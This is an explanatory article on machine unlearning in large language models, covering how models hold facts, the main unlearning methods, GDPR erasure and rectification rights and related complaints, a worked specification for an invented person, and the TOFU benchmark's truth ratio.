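# Specifying and measuring the unlearning of personal data and false claims in large language models

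## What it means for a language model to unlearn something

Machine unlearning is the practice of changing a trained model so that chosen training data or knowledge no longer affects it, without retraining it from scratch. Researchers first developed it for small statistical models. Since about 2022, much of the work has concerned large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment (a token). Developers want unlearning for many purposes, including copyright and safety. Two other purposes concern particular statements about the world. One is erasing a real person's information, such as a home address that the model can reproduce. The other is correcting a false claim, meaning an untrue statement that the model makes or acts on, whether or not it appeared in the training text. Both involve removing content, but a false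 claim normally has to be replaced with the truth, while personal information is usually true and needs no replacement.

### How a model holds a fact

A language model consists of a fixed computation and a large set of numbers called weights. A model with eight billion weights now counts as small. The weights start out random. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An optimiser then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. This reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If many documents mention that the Golden Gate Bridge is in San Francisco, weights that make "San Francisco" probable in the right places give a lower loss, so training tends towards such weights without any step that writes the fact down.

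Researchers partly understand what the weights come to encode. Most language models are transformers, stacks of layers in which an attention part moves information between positions in the text and a feed-forward part transforms the information at each position. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) credits Geva and colleagues (2021) with showing that feed-forward layers act as key-value memories, and Meng and colleagues (2022) with showing how to locate and edit what they store. Leaving out constant terms, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the computation as

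$$\mathrm{FF}(x)=\sum_i \phi(xW_K)_i\,W_{V,i}$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers that represents the text at one position. Each column of $W_K$ is a key, a pattern that the layer compares with $x$. The function $\phi$ turns the strength of each match into an activation, and the layer adds up the corresponding values, the rows of $W_V$, each multiplied by its activation. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an idealised case in which a single large weight connecting a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature to an "in San Francisco" feature would encode the whole fact.

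A language model does not keep each fact in a single weight, so a fact can't be deleted by setting one weight to zero. The kind of component that holds facts also differs between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) places factual associations mainly in early feed-forward layers for GPT-type models and in early attention layers for the Qwen family. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer a question about it. Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they replaced the internal signals for her name with those for Bill Gates in some layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". Across 2,000 prompts per model, the smallest set averaged about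 six layers in Llama 3.1 8B and eight in Qwen3 8B, often with gaps between them. For roughly 80% of the facts in each model, they also found a second set of layers that worked, usually larger and deeper in the model.

Hochman and colleagues caution that they found these second paths by intervening on the models, which may not use them in ordinary operation. The paths still matter for unlearning, because an unlearning method is also an intervention, and one that disables the usual path may well leave the second in place.

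A developer can find a row in a database and delete it without changing the other rows. But Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) write in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can cleanly identify and delete a specific training example from a model's parameters. A developer can delete a document from the training dataset, but this only affects models trained afterward.

### Retraining as the standard

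The idea of machine unlearning came from this gap between datasets and models, and Yinzhi Cao and Junfeng Yang coined the term in 2015. As *A Review on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes it, their method placed a small number of summations between the data and the learning algorithm, so that the algorithm depended only on the sums. A record could then be deleted by subtracting its contribution from the sums and updating the model. *Making AI Forget You*, by Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), started from an email from UK Biobank, a medical database of half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn. They built deletion procedures for k-means clustering, a simple way to sort data points into groups, that ran on average more than 100 times faster than repeating the computation.

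*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule and Chandrasekaran, 2019) generalised the approach with a scheme called SISA. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their outputs, so that a deletion request requires retraining only the model whose shard held the record. This made retraining 4.63 times faster on a dataset of purchases but only 1.36 times faster on a harder image-recognition task. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) say in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* that they were the first to make a language model unlearn specific sequences of tokens. Their motive was the right to erasure in privacy law.

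All this work shares a standard of success, which Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set out formally. Let $D$ be the training data. The forget set $F$ holds the examples that stand for what the model should no longer hold, and the retain set $R$ those that stand for what it should keep. In the strict formulation $F$ is a part of $D$ and $R$ is all the rest. Let $\Theta_R$ be a model trained on $R$ alone and $\Theta'$ the model that comes out of the unlearning procedure. Exact unlearning requires

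$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta')=\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the probability distribution over possible weights. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data end with different weights. Approximate unlearning asks only that some chosen distance between the two distributions stay below a tolerance, $\mathrm{Dist}(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R))\le\tau$. In a common version, borrowed from the privacy literature, the probability of any outcome under one procedure may exceed its probability under the other by at most a factor $e^{\varepsilon}$, plus a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ that factor is about 1.1.

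Retraining from scratch trivially meets the exact definition but requires a whole training run. Sharding meets it with less computation, but only for models built that way from the start. Bogen and colleagues note that nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B afterwards. Most methods for language models therefore aim for approximate unlearning, usually with no proven tolerance.

In practice, a developer asked to erase a person often does not know which training documents mention them. The usual solution, according to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025), is to construct a forget set $F$ of text samples about the person. These samples may never have been in the training data, in which case "the same model without $F$" is no longer well defined.

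### Three different aims

Researchers use the word "unlearning" for at least three aims. The first is to remove the influence of particular documents, so that the model becomes what it would have been had it never trained on them. The second is to remove a piece of knowledge, wherever it came from. The third is only to change what the model outputs, regardless of what the weights still contain.

Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, distinguish removing a forget set's influence from removing the knowledge it carries. Removing the influence means making the model match one retrained without the forget set. Removing the knowledge means making it match one retrained without any of the training examples that carry that knowledge, and the forget set may be only a sample of these. Suppose the model would have predicted the forget-set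 examples just as well without training on them, because the remaining data taught it the same thing. Then removing their influence means leaving the model as it is, while removing the knowledge would take a large change.

The boundaries of a piece of knowledge are also unclear. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that has to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop stating that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. No property of the training data determines the answer, so someone has to decide.

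Suppose a woman's phone number appears in a forum post and a company directory, both in the training data. If the developer retrains the model without the post, this completely removes the post's influence, but the model may still output the number because it is in the directory. If the developer instead keeps the data and trains the model to decline questions about her, the model's output changes, but both documents still influence its weights.

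A model can complete a passage word for word even after it is retrained without any exact copy of that passage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights and collected 50-token passages whose second half the model could reproduce word for word from the first. The researchers deleted every exact copy of those passages from the data and trained again from scratch, but the new models still completed up to 40% of them. When the researchers deleted any stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models still completed about 1%. The completed passages that the researchers traced had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and under the strictest filter most were predictable patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Retraining removed the influence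 of the deleted text, but deleting only exact copies left similar text in the data. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the deletion with 1,000 passages on a one-billion-weight model, and a significant fraction again remained extractable.

Researchers disagree about what to call unlearning. Yoon and colleagues would reserve "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified dataset. Triantafillou and colleagues would call that "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of knowledge. Common usage covers all three aims, so a claim that a model has "unlearned" something leaves unclear which aim is meant unless it says more.

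After unlearning, information has been removed if it can no longer be obtained from the weights, and suppressed if it is still in the weights but the model or a filter keeps it out of the output. Retraining without a document does not guarantee removal, as the phone number example shows, and a model that never outputs the number may only be suppressing it.

### The main families of methods

The simplest method runs training backwards. Jang and colleagues took the ordinary training loss on a passage $x$,

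$$\ell(x;\theta)=-\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $p_\theta(x_t\mid x_{<t})$ for the probability of each token given those before it, and adjusted the weights to raise this loss instead of lowering it. The procedure is known as gradient ascent. Because it can damage everything else the model does, later versions usually add a term that holds the loss down on the retain set:

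$$\min_\theta\;-\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big[\ell(x;\theta)\big]$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. The difficulty with the forget term is that the loss on a passage can grow without limit, so the optimiser keeps increasing it long after the passage has become extremely improbable. Jang and colleagues saw little harm to general ability in their larger models (up to 2.7 billion weights) when they unlearned a few passages, but substantial harm when they tried many at once. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, call such methods notoriously unstable at scale.

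Negative preference optimisation (NPO) puts a brake on the forget term. It compares the current probability of an unwanted response $y$ to a prompt $x$ with the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and minimises

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

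At the start, the two probabilities are equal and the push on the weights is the same as in gradient ascent. The push weakens as the response becomes less probable. With $\beta=0.1$, it falls to about 2% of its original strength for a twenty-token response whose tokens have each become ten times less probable. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this weakening disappears and the method becomes gradient ascent.

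Both methods act on particular strings, and lowering the probability of one string raises the probability of others. Triantafillou and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Li and colleagues that after either treatment a model may stop producing the target sentence but produce a paraphrase with the same content. Developers usually train language models in stages, on different data with different objectives. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) shows that the outcome of methods using only forget-set gradients depends on the order of those stages, so no such method that ignores the order can match retraining in every case. The result as stated does not cover objectives with a retain term, which use more than forget-set gradients, but this does not show that they succeed.

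Refusal training changes the model's answers without trying to remove the information from its weights. The developer trains the model on questions about the forget set paired with replies such as "I don't know", which teaches it to abstain. *SoK* (2025), a survey, presents this general kind of suppression as the pragmatic choice, on the grounds that true removal often requires modifying every parameter. A model that always abstains may differ visibly from a retrained one, which might instead guess incorrectly.

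Model editing finds the layers that matter for a fact and makes a small change to their weights, so that the model links the same subject to a different attribute. In a standard example, the edited model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and it should do so for rephrased questions too. Qiu and colleagues note that editing aims for a predefined new answer, whereas unlearning need not supply one. That makes editing a natural candidate for correcting false claims. But earlier research found that the best places to edit a fact often differ from the places where localisation methods find it, and Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits work by interrupting a necessary step in recall. If so, a successful edit is weak evidence that the old association has been removed.

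Filters don't change the model. An input filter blocks certain questions, and an output filter blocks certain answers before the user sees them. Filters are easy to change, but they only suppress information, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without them. A filter also has to recognise what it blocks, which Bogen and colleagues illustrate with Spiderman. A filter that catches one woman's phone number therefore needs some record of that number, or another way to recognise it, somewhere in the system that was supposed to unlearn it.

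## Turning a person's legal request into a target that can be tested

People who complain about a chatbot usually describe what it said. They write that it gave out their home address or called them a criminal, and that this must stop. In the European Union, such a complaint can have legal force under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. But the regulation's terms fit records in a database better than they fit a trained model, so the company has to decide exactly what the model should no longer do and how to check.

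### What the GDPR requires

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable human being. Most technical papers use the narrower term PII (personally identifiable information, such as a name, address or phone number). A false statement about someone is also personal data. Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a chatbot, this is normally the company that offers it.

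Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires the controller to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay, whether or not anyone has complained. Article 16 lets a person demand the rectification of inaccurate data about them. Article 17 lets them demand erasure, but only on certain grounds, such as that the controller processed the data unlawfully, or that the person objected under Article 21 and the controller has no overriding reason to continue. Exceptions to this right include freedom of expression and information, so a politician who wants an accurate report of a conviction erased will often fail.

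A person whom a chatbot falsely calls a criminal can ask for the claim to be rectified or erased, but a person whose true address is circulating can only ask for erasure, because there is nothing to correct. For a language model, the hard part is deciding what counts as erasure, which the GDPR does not define.

### Whether weights contain personal data

The rights in Articles 16 and 17 apply to personal data that the controller processes. If a model's weights contain no personal data, these rights can apply only to the chatbot's inputs and outputs.

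The data protection authority of the German city of Hamburg argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that storing a language model is not processing personal data. Training leaves behind only weights, which encode statistical relations between tokens, and the authority argued that no token or weight relates to a particular person. Researchers had extracted personal details from models, but the authority replied that such attacks can take disproportionate effort and that a matching output may be a coincidence. On this view, a person can demand changes to a chatbot's output but has no claim against the model itself.

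The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, reached a different conclusion in December 2024. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters, which still carry it in a different mathematical form. A model trained on personal data is therefore not automatically anonymous, and authorities have to judge each model individually. For a model to count as anonymous, the likelihood that someone directly extracts personal data about the people in the training data must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that someone obtains such data through queries, intentionally or not. Both conditions must hold for each of those people, taking into account all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

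Hamburg's premise about single weights agrees with the research on how models hold facts, but its conclusion does not follow. A compressed file may contain a person's medical history even though no single byte of it relates to them. The Board makes a similar point about data in machine-readable formats. Hamburg's argument about effort is better, because a fact that nobody can realistically extract from a model harms nobody. But the effort required varies between models and between facts, and some models complete whole passages word for word, which makes it hard to defend a general claim that models contain no personal data. The Board's case-by-case test allows for models from which extraction is impractical.

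The Board wrote its test for whole models, while a single request covers only one person's data. A company that removes one woman's address has not made its model anonymous, since the model may still hold data about millions of other people. The test is still useful for a single request because the specification also has to settle how likely it is that someone could obtain the data and what means they might use. The Board sets no numerical threshold for an "insignificant" likelihood. It also warns that a model that withstands well-known attacks may still be vulnerable to others.

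### What regulators and courts have decided so far

Several people have tried to enforce these rights against OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, complained to the Austrian data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. OpenAI had refused to correct it. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, the company said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. The Austrian authority decided that it was not solely responsible for the case, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit in January 2025. It was still pending in December 2025, according to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*.

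The second complaint concerns a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never been charged with a crime, asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint (noyb, 2025), it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and been sentenced to 21 years. The story was invented, but his home town and the number and sex of his children were right. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and fine-tune (train further) the model to produce accurate results about him. The Irish authority has since taken the lead on the case, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026.

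ChatGPT no longer produces this story. noyb attributes the change to a newer version that searches the web when someone asks about a person. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Norway* records that both noyb and Holmen worry that the model may have retained the false information. If so, the search results suppress it without removing it, and it could return whenever the model answers without searching. "Accurate results" also needs interpretation, because for a man with no public profile, the most accurate answer may be that the model has no information about him.

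A third case, which began in the Netherlands and ended in a settlement, shows how little a company may be able to find out about its own training data. A user had asked OpenAI for a copy of all their personal data used in training. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025), OpenAI replied that its training data is not linked to identities or indexed by person. It could search for an exact identifier, such as a verified email address, but that would not find every mention of someone. OpenAI found no instance of the user's email address and promised to filter the user's verified data out of future training runs. The user did not respond further, and the Commission treated the complaint as resolved.

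In November 2024 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, imposed the largest penalty, fining OpenAI €15 million and ordering it to run a six-month information campaign. The Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a court of first instance, annulled the whole order on 18 March 2026, holding that the Garante should have handed the proceedings over to the Irish authority. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company that operates across borders deals mainly with the authority of the country where it has its main EU establishment. The Irish authority had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, while the Italian proceedings were still open. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law.

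Even if the court had upheld the fine, its ruling would have settled little about erasure, because the Garante's allegations concerned the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks, an unreported data breach and a missing information campaign. An earlier Garante order, from April 2023, was more relevant because it required OpenAI to let people have false data about them rectified, or erased if rectification proved technically unfeasible. None of these proceedings has produced a ruling on what a company must do to a model's weights, and the two complaints that might lead to one are both in Dublin.

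### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The EU may change the rules before those complaints end. The European Commission has proposed amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026. The amendments are not yet law. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, with negotiations to follow. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, but the Board and the EU institutions' own data protection supervisor strongly opposed this (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The Council would keep the existing definition, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

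The part closest to unlearning concerns special categories of data, such as health, religion and political opinions. In the Council's text, a company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Commission's version, quoted by Pinsent Masons, excuses a company from removing the data if that would take disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering a model that has memorised it. Both versions would make suppression a lawful substitute for removal, but only for these categories. They do not include home addresses or criminal convictions, and the GDPR covers convictions separately in Article 10. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* adds that little practical guidance exists on erasing sensitive data from a trained model, so a company could find the exception easy to invoke.

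A new Article 88bis would also affect erasure, though indirectly. It would confirm that companies may process personal data without consent to develop and run AI, on the basis of a "legitimate interest". Cornelißen reads it as keeping the duty to weigh that interest against the person's, while noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that it would in effect assume that the company's interest prevails. On either reading, people would find it harder to demand erasure on the ground that the training was unlawful, and more of them would have to rely on the right to object, which the Council's text keeps.

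### From the request to a specification

An invented case illustrates the remaining choices. Ana Verel is an accountant in the town of Corvane. A language model outputs her true home address, 27 Tallow Lane, and the false claim that she was convicted of fraud in 2019. She gave evidence for the prosecution in the trial of Dorian Pell, who was convicted. A similar error affected a real journalist, mentioned by heise online, whom ChatGPT described as a criminal after confusing him with the court cases he had covered.

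The company first has to decide what unit of information to erase. The smallest is an exact string, such as "27 Tallow Lane, Corvane". This is easy to test, but the model could pass and still answer "number 27, Tallow Lane" or give the map coordinates. The next is a record, such as a line in a leaked customer list with Ana's name, address and phone number. A record suits the retraining standard, but other documents may contain the same address. The third is an attribute, here Ana's home address in any wording and from any source. The largest is everything about her, which would also remove her profession and her published work.

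An attribute is usually the best match for what the person wants, but someone has to decide what it includes. Corvane is part of the address, for example, but the company might reasonably let the model keep the town. If the model keeps several harmless-looking details about Ana, a stranger may also be able to combine them to work out the one it was supposed to forget. *UnPII*, a paper discussed below, cites a finding that postcode, date of birth and gender together identify 87% of Americans.

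**The sources.** The company then looks for the documents that contain the information. As the Dutch case shows, it may be able to search only for exact identifiers, which would miss a newsletter that mentions "Ana, at the blue house on Tallow Lane". In Liu and colleagues' retraining experiments, models could still complete many passages after the researchers had deleted every exact copy. A specification should therefore list the sources the company found and describe how it searched, so that testing can show whether it missed any. It should also cover the documents that a chatbot retrieves by searching the web, since changing the model's weights does not affect them.

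The target must also specify what the model should keep. If another Ana Verel is a cellist in a different city, the model should still be able to describe her. It should also keep what it knows about the requester's employer, her neighbours and the Pell trial. These facts belong in the retain set. Those closest to the deleted information are the most informative, because a model that still answers questions about world capitals may well have forgotten the cellist.

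**The desired answer.** If a stranger asks where Ana lives after the erasure, the safest target is the answer the model would give about a private person who was not in its training data, normally "I don't know." A guess may produce an invented address, which would be new and inaccurate personal data about her and might send the stranger to someone else's home. Replying that Ana Verel's address has been erased would confirm that the model had it. For the false conviction, the answer should be that she was not convicted if someone asks about it, but it should not mention fraud if someone only asks who she is, because even a denial links her name to the accusation.

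**The tester's access.** A tester who can only type questions will miss information that a filter or refusal training holds back. A tester with the weights can directly measure the probability the model assigns to the address, or train the model briefly to see whether the address returns. The Board says an assessment of anonymity should also consider direct access to the model, and that authorities may expect different levels of testing for a public model and one only employees can use. A sensible rule is to give the tester at least as much access as a determined outsider could get, including the weights if the company publishes them.

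**The pass threshold.** "Insignificant" has to become a number, and here some simple statistics help. Suppose the model reveals the address in a fraction $p$ of its answers to a certain mix of questions. The chance that $n$ independent answers contain no leak is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so a tester who sees no leak in 3,000 answers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.1%. If strangers asked about Ana 200 times a year, a rate of 0.1% would mean one disclosure every five years on average. Whether that is insignificant is a judgement about harm, and it should be stricter for someone hiding from a violent former partner than for someone who is tired of junk mail. The calculation covers only the kinds of question the tester sampled. It gives no protection against an attacker who finds a better prompt.

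### Weighting attributes by risk

A company with thousands of requests may want to put more effort into the dangerous ones. Jeon, Kwon and Koo (2026), in *UnPII*, propose a way to do this. They score each type of personal detail from 0 to 1 on seven factors: how uniquely it identifies someone, how sensitive it is, how useful it is to an attacker, how easily it links to other data, how hard it is to change, how widely it gets exposed in normal use, and how severe the legal consequences of a leak are. The organisation sets the scores and the weight of each factor. For $l$ exposed details and $k$ factors, with scores $a_{ij}$ and weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to one for each detail, the risk index $R$ is

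$$r=\lambda k l+\sum_{i=1}^{l}\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_{ij}\,a_{ij},\qquad R=\tanh(r)$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps the index below 1, and $\lambda=0.025$ adds a small fixed amount for every detail. (The paper's own formula multiplies the weighted scores where this one adds them. Its text describes an inner product, which is a sum, and only the sum fits its simulations, in which five or more details bring the index close to 1.)

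Suppose Ana's address has a weighted average score of 0.8 and her job title 0.2. With seven factors, the address alone gives $r=0.175+0.8=0.975$ and $R\approx0.75$, while the job title alone gives $R\approx0.36$. If the model exposes both, $R$ is about 0.87. The method multiplies the forgetting part of the training loss by $R$, so the address gets about twice as much weight as the job title. This scaling works with existing methods such as gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation.

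Jeon and colleagues tested it on 1,700 synthetic examples. They report that it improved forgetting accuracy by up to 11.8% over the unweighted methods, the model's general usefulness by up to 6.3%, and a combined measure of forgetting, usefulness and generalisation by up to 5%. Training took 27.5% longer on average.

The index can reasonably be used to set priorities, but it can't replace a threshold. The organisation chooses the weights and may set a factor to zero, so a company could give a low score to a detail that matters a great deal to the person concerned. Under the GDPR, Ana's right to have a detail erased is just as strong when the detail is low-risk. The index also can't distinguish between cases in which a model exposes many details about someone, because all of them score close to 1. Finally, the method assumes that the company has no retain set. That may be realistic during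 training, but a tester still needs one to check that the model has kept what it knew about the cellist.

### The forget set is another copy

To train the model to unlearn Ana's address, the company normally has to create a forget set that pairs her name with the address in dozens of phrasings. It also needs the same information to test for leaks. Before the request, the address may have been scattered through billions of unindexed documents, but now it is also in a short, clearly labelled file that engineers, contractors and outside testers may all want to copy.

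The UnPII procedure can easily spread such a copy, because its first step sends the model's outputs to an external language model, such as GPT-4o mini, to find the personal details in them. This is harmless when the people are synthetic, but with real requests the company would be giving another company the details that people want erased.

A tester can check a model's answers for an exact address while storing only its hash, a fixed-length code that a program computes from the address and that nobody can directly reverse. The tester computes the hash of each address in the answers and looks for a match. An attacker who knows every address in the country could also hash them all and find the one that matches, which for 30 million addresses takes an ordinary computer less than a minute. Mixing a secret key into the computation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Hashes cannot catch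 paraphrases such as "the blue house", so a company that wants to catch them has to keep the address in readable form somewhere, at least until the tests are over. The specification should therefore state who may see the address and when they must delete it.

### When a filter on a name is enough

A company can quickly install a filter that stops a chatbot from discussing a person, which helps because the GDPR gives it one month to respond to a request, with up to two more for complex ones. Whether the filter also satisfies the request depends on the legal view and on who can access the model. On the Hamburg view, a filter may be all that the law requires, since the person's rights cover only the model's inputs and outputs. On the Board's view, measures on a model's outputs can lower the likelihood that someone obtains data through queries, but may do nothing about direct extraction. A filter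 is therefore easiest to defend when the company keeps the weights secure and outsiders can only query the model, and can't be defended when the company publishes the weights.

A filter can't correct false information. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form as ChatGPT faces criticism*, OpenAI refused the request from the public figure with the wrong birthday partly because it could not filter out the date without affecting all other information about the person.

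Much of the harm from blocking a name falls on other people who share it. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off any reply containing the name David Mayer. OpenAI restored the name and said that a tool had flagged it by mistake. Several other names also cut replies short, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a criminal in a bribery scandal he had helped expose. ChatGPT then could not draft a CV for any other Brian Hood or summarise an article that quoted him, and a teacher with a pupil of that name could not use it to sort the class list. None of these namesakes had asked for the block, and OpenAI had no simple way to learn how many of them there were.

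A narrower filter can look for the name and address together. It doesn't block answers about the cellist, but it misses answers that refer to Ana as "the accountant from the Pell trial". A company might reasonably install this filter on the day the request arrives and record it as temporary, with a deadline for the model itself to pass the test.

### Both of Ana Verel's specifications

The company in the table below runs a chatbot and also publishes the model's weights, so a filter alone can't satisfy either request. It has confirmed Ana's identity and seen an official extract showing that she has no convictions.

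| | Erasing the home address | Correcting the fraud conviction |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal basis** | Erasure under Article 17, after an objection under Article 21. | Rectification under Article 16, supported by the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d). |
| **Unit** | One attribute: the link between this Ana Verel and 27 Tallow Lane, in any wording or language. Coordinates and recognisable descriptions of the house count. The name of the town does not. | One claim: that this Ana Verel committed, or was charged with or convicted of, fraud. Paraphrases and hints such as "her criminal past" count. |
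| **Sources** | A club newsletter, a leaked customer list and any near-copies. The company deletes them from its training data and excludes them from the chatbot's web search. | No original source makes the claim. The company keeps the news reports of the Pell trial, and excludes web pages that repeat the chatbot's error. |
| **Must be kept** | Ana's profession and employer; the cellist Ana Verel; other residents and businesses of Tallow Lane. | The same facts about Ana and the cellist; Dorian Pell's conviction; Ana's evidence at the trial; real fraud convictions of other accountants. |
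| **Desired answer** | The model says that it does not know, as it would for a private person it had never encountered. It invents no address and gives no sign that it once had one. | To a direct question: she has no fraud conviction, and she gave evidence for the prosecution in the Pell trial. To a general question about her: no mention of any accusation. |
| **Tester's access** | The published weights, including brief further training and quantised copies (copies with the weights stored at lower precision). Also the chatbot, with web search on and off. | The same. |
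| **Pass threshold** | No leak in 3,000 sampled answers. When the tester ranks 1,000 Corvane addresses by the probability the model gives them as Ana's, the true one is not in the top 50. Accuracy on 2,000 questions about the kept facts falls by at most two percentage points. | No sampled answer out of 3,000 asserts or implies the claim. At least 95% of 500 direct questions get the desired answer. The limit for the kept facts is the same. |
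| **Handling of the test data** | Two named employees hold the address in readable form. They repeat the test on each new release and delete the file when the company retires the model. | The company stores the official extract apart from the test questions, and deletes it once it has verified the claim. |

A model can fail the ranking test by chance. One that had never seen Ana's address would place it among the top 50 of 1,000 about one time in twenty, so a single failure warrants a closer look but does not prove that the model holds the address. A pass is also limited evidence, because an address that ranks 60th passes even if something other than chance put it there. The tests in the right-hand column require someone to judge whether an answer implies a crime, which is harder than looking for a street name.

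The company should check both specifications on the same final model, because training the model to meet one can make it fail the other. If the developer erases Ana's address by training the model to decline every question about her, the model will also decline to say that she was never convicted. If the developer corrects the conviction by training on short biographies of her, one of them might contain the address. Meeting both specifications doesn't change the copies of the old weights that other people have already downloaded. The company can publish a new version and ask them to switch, but it can't make them.

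## Comparing the model with one that never saw the data

The company chose the thresholds in Ana Verel's specification. Suppose the model assigns a probability of one in 300 to "27 Tallow Lane" as her address. If her town has 300 houses, a model trained without any data about her could assign the same probability, but if it has 30,000, that probability would suggest that the model had learned something about her. Most researchers therefore compare the unlearned model with a reference model trained in the same way but without the forget set.

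A model that never saw the data rarely scores zero, because the remaining data may resemble what was left out or the question may reveal part of the answer. *Do Influence-Derived Data Perturbations Enable Machine Unlearning?* (2026) therefore recommends reporting the gap between the unlearned model and one retrained without the data.

The comparison works only for information that came from documents someone can leave out of the training data. No document contained the claim about Ana's fraud conviction, so there is nothing to leave out, and a retrained model might well make the same false claim.

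### TOFU's invented authors

For a real person, building the reference would mean repeating the model's whole training run. The benchmark *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning; Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using 200 invented authors, whom no model learned about in its original training. Researchers fine-tune an existing model on all 200 authors, and build the reference by fine-tuning a second copy of the original model without the authors to be forgotten. Maini and colleagues ran all their experiments on two graphics processors.

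GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author, 4,000 pairs in all. In a trial version, most of the authors were born in the 1970s and had books with words such as "echoes" and "whispers" in the title. A model could have guessed such details without reading about the authors. For the final version, the researchers gave GPT-4 a birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' occupations for each author, along with title words from real books.

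After fine-tuning on all 200 authors, Llama-2-7B reproduced the answers almost perfectly. Its score for overlap with the correct wording rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The benchmark has three forget sets, with 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total), and the other authors form the retain set. The size of the forget set limits how much computation an unlearning method may use, which rules out retraining.

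### The truth ratio

A model may stop giving an answer in one wording and still know it. Maini and colleagues therefore measure how strongly the model prefers a correct answer to false ones. For each question $q$, GPT-4 rewords the correct answer, giving $\tilde a$, and writes five false answers in the same style, which form the set $A$. The truth ratio is

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat a\in A}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

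where $|\hat a|$ and $|\tilde a|$ are the numbers of tokens in the answers. A long answer has a low total probability simply because it is long, and the exponent corrects for this by turning the total into an average per token. A ten-token answer with a total probability of 0.006, for example, has an average of about 0.6. The formula uses the reworded answer because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording.

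One TOFU question is about the genre that an author called Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the false answers is romance. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration.

| Model | Correct answer, reworded | False answers, average | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| After unlearning | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
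| After excessive unlearning | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3.00 |
| Reference | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.94 |

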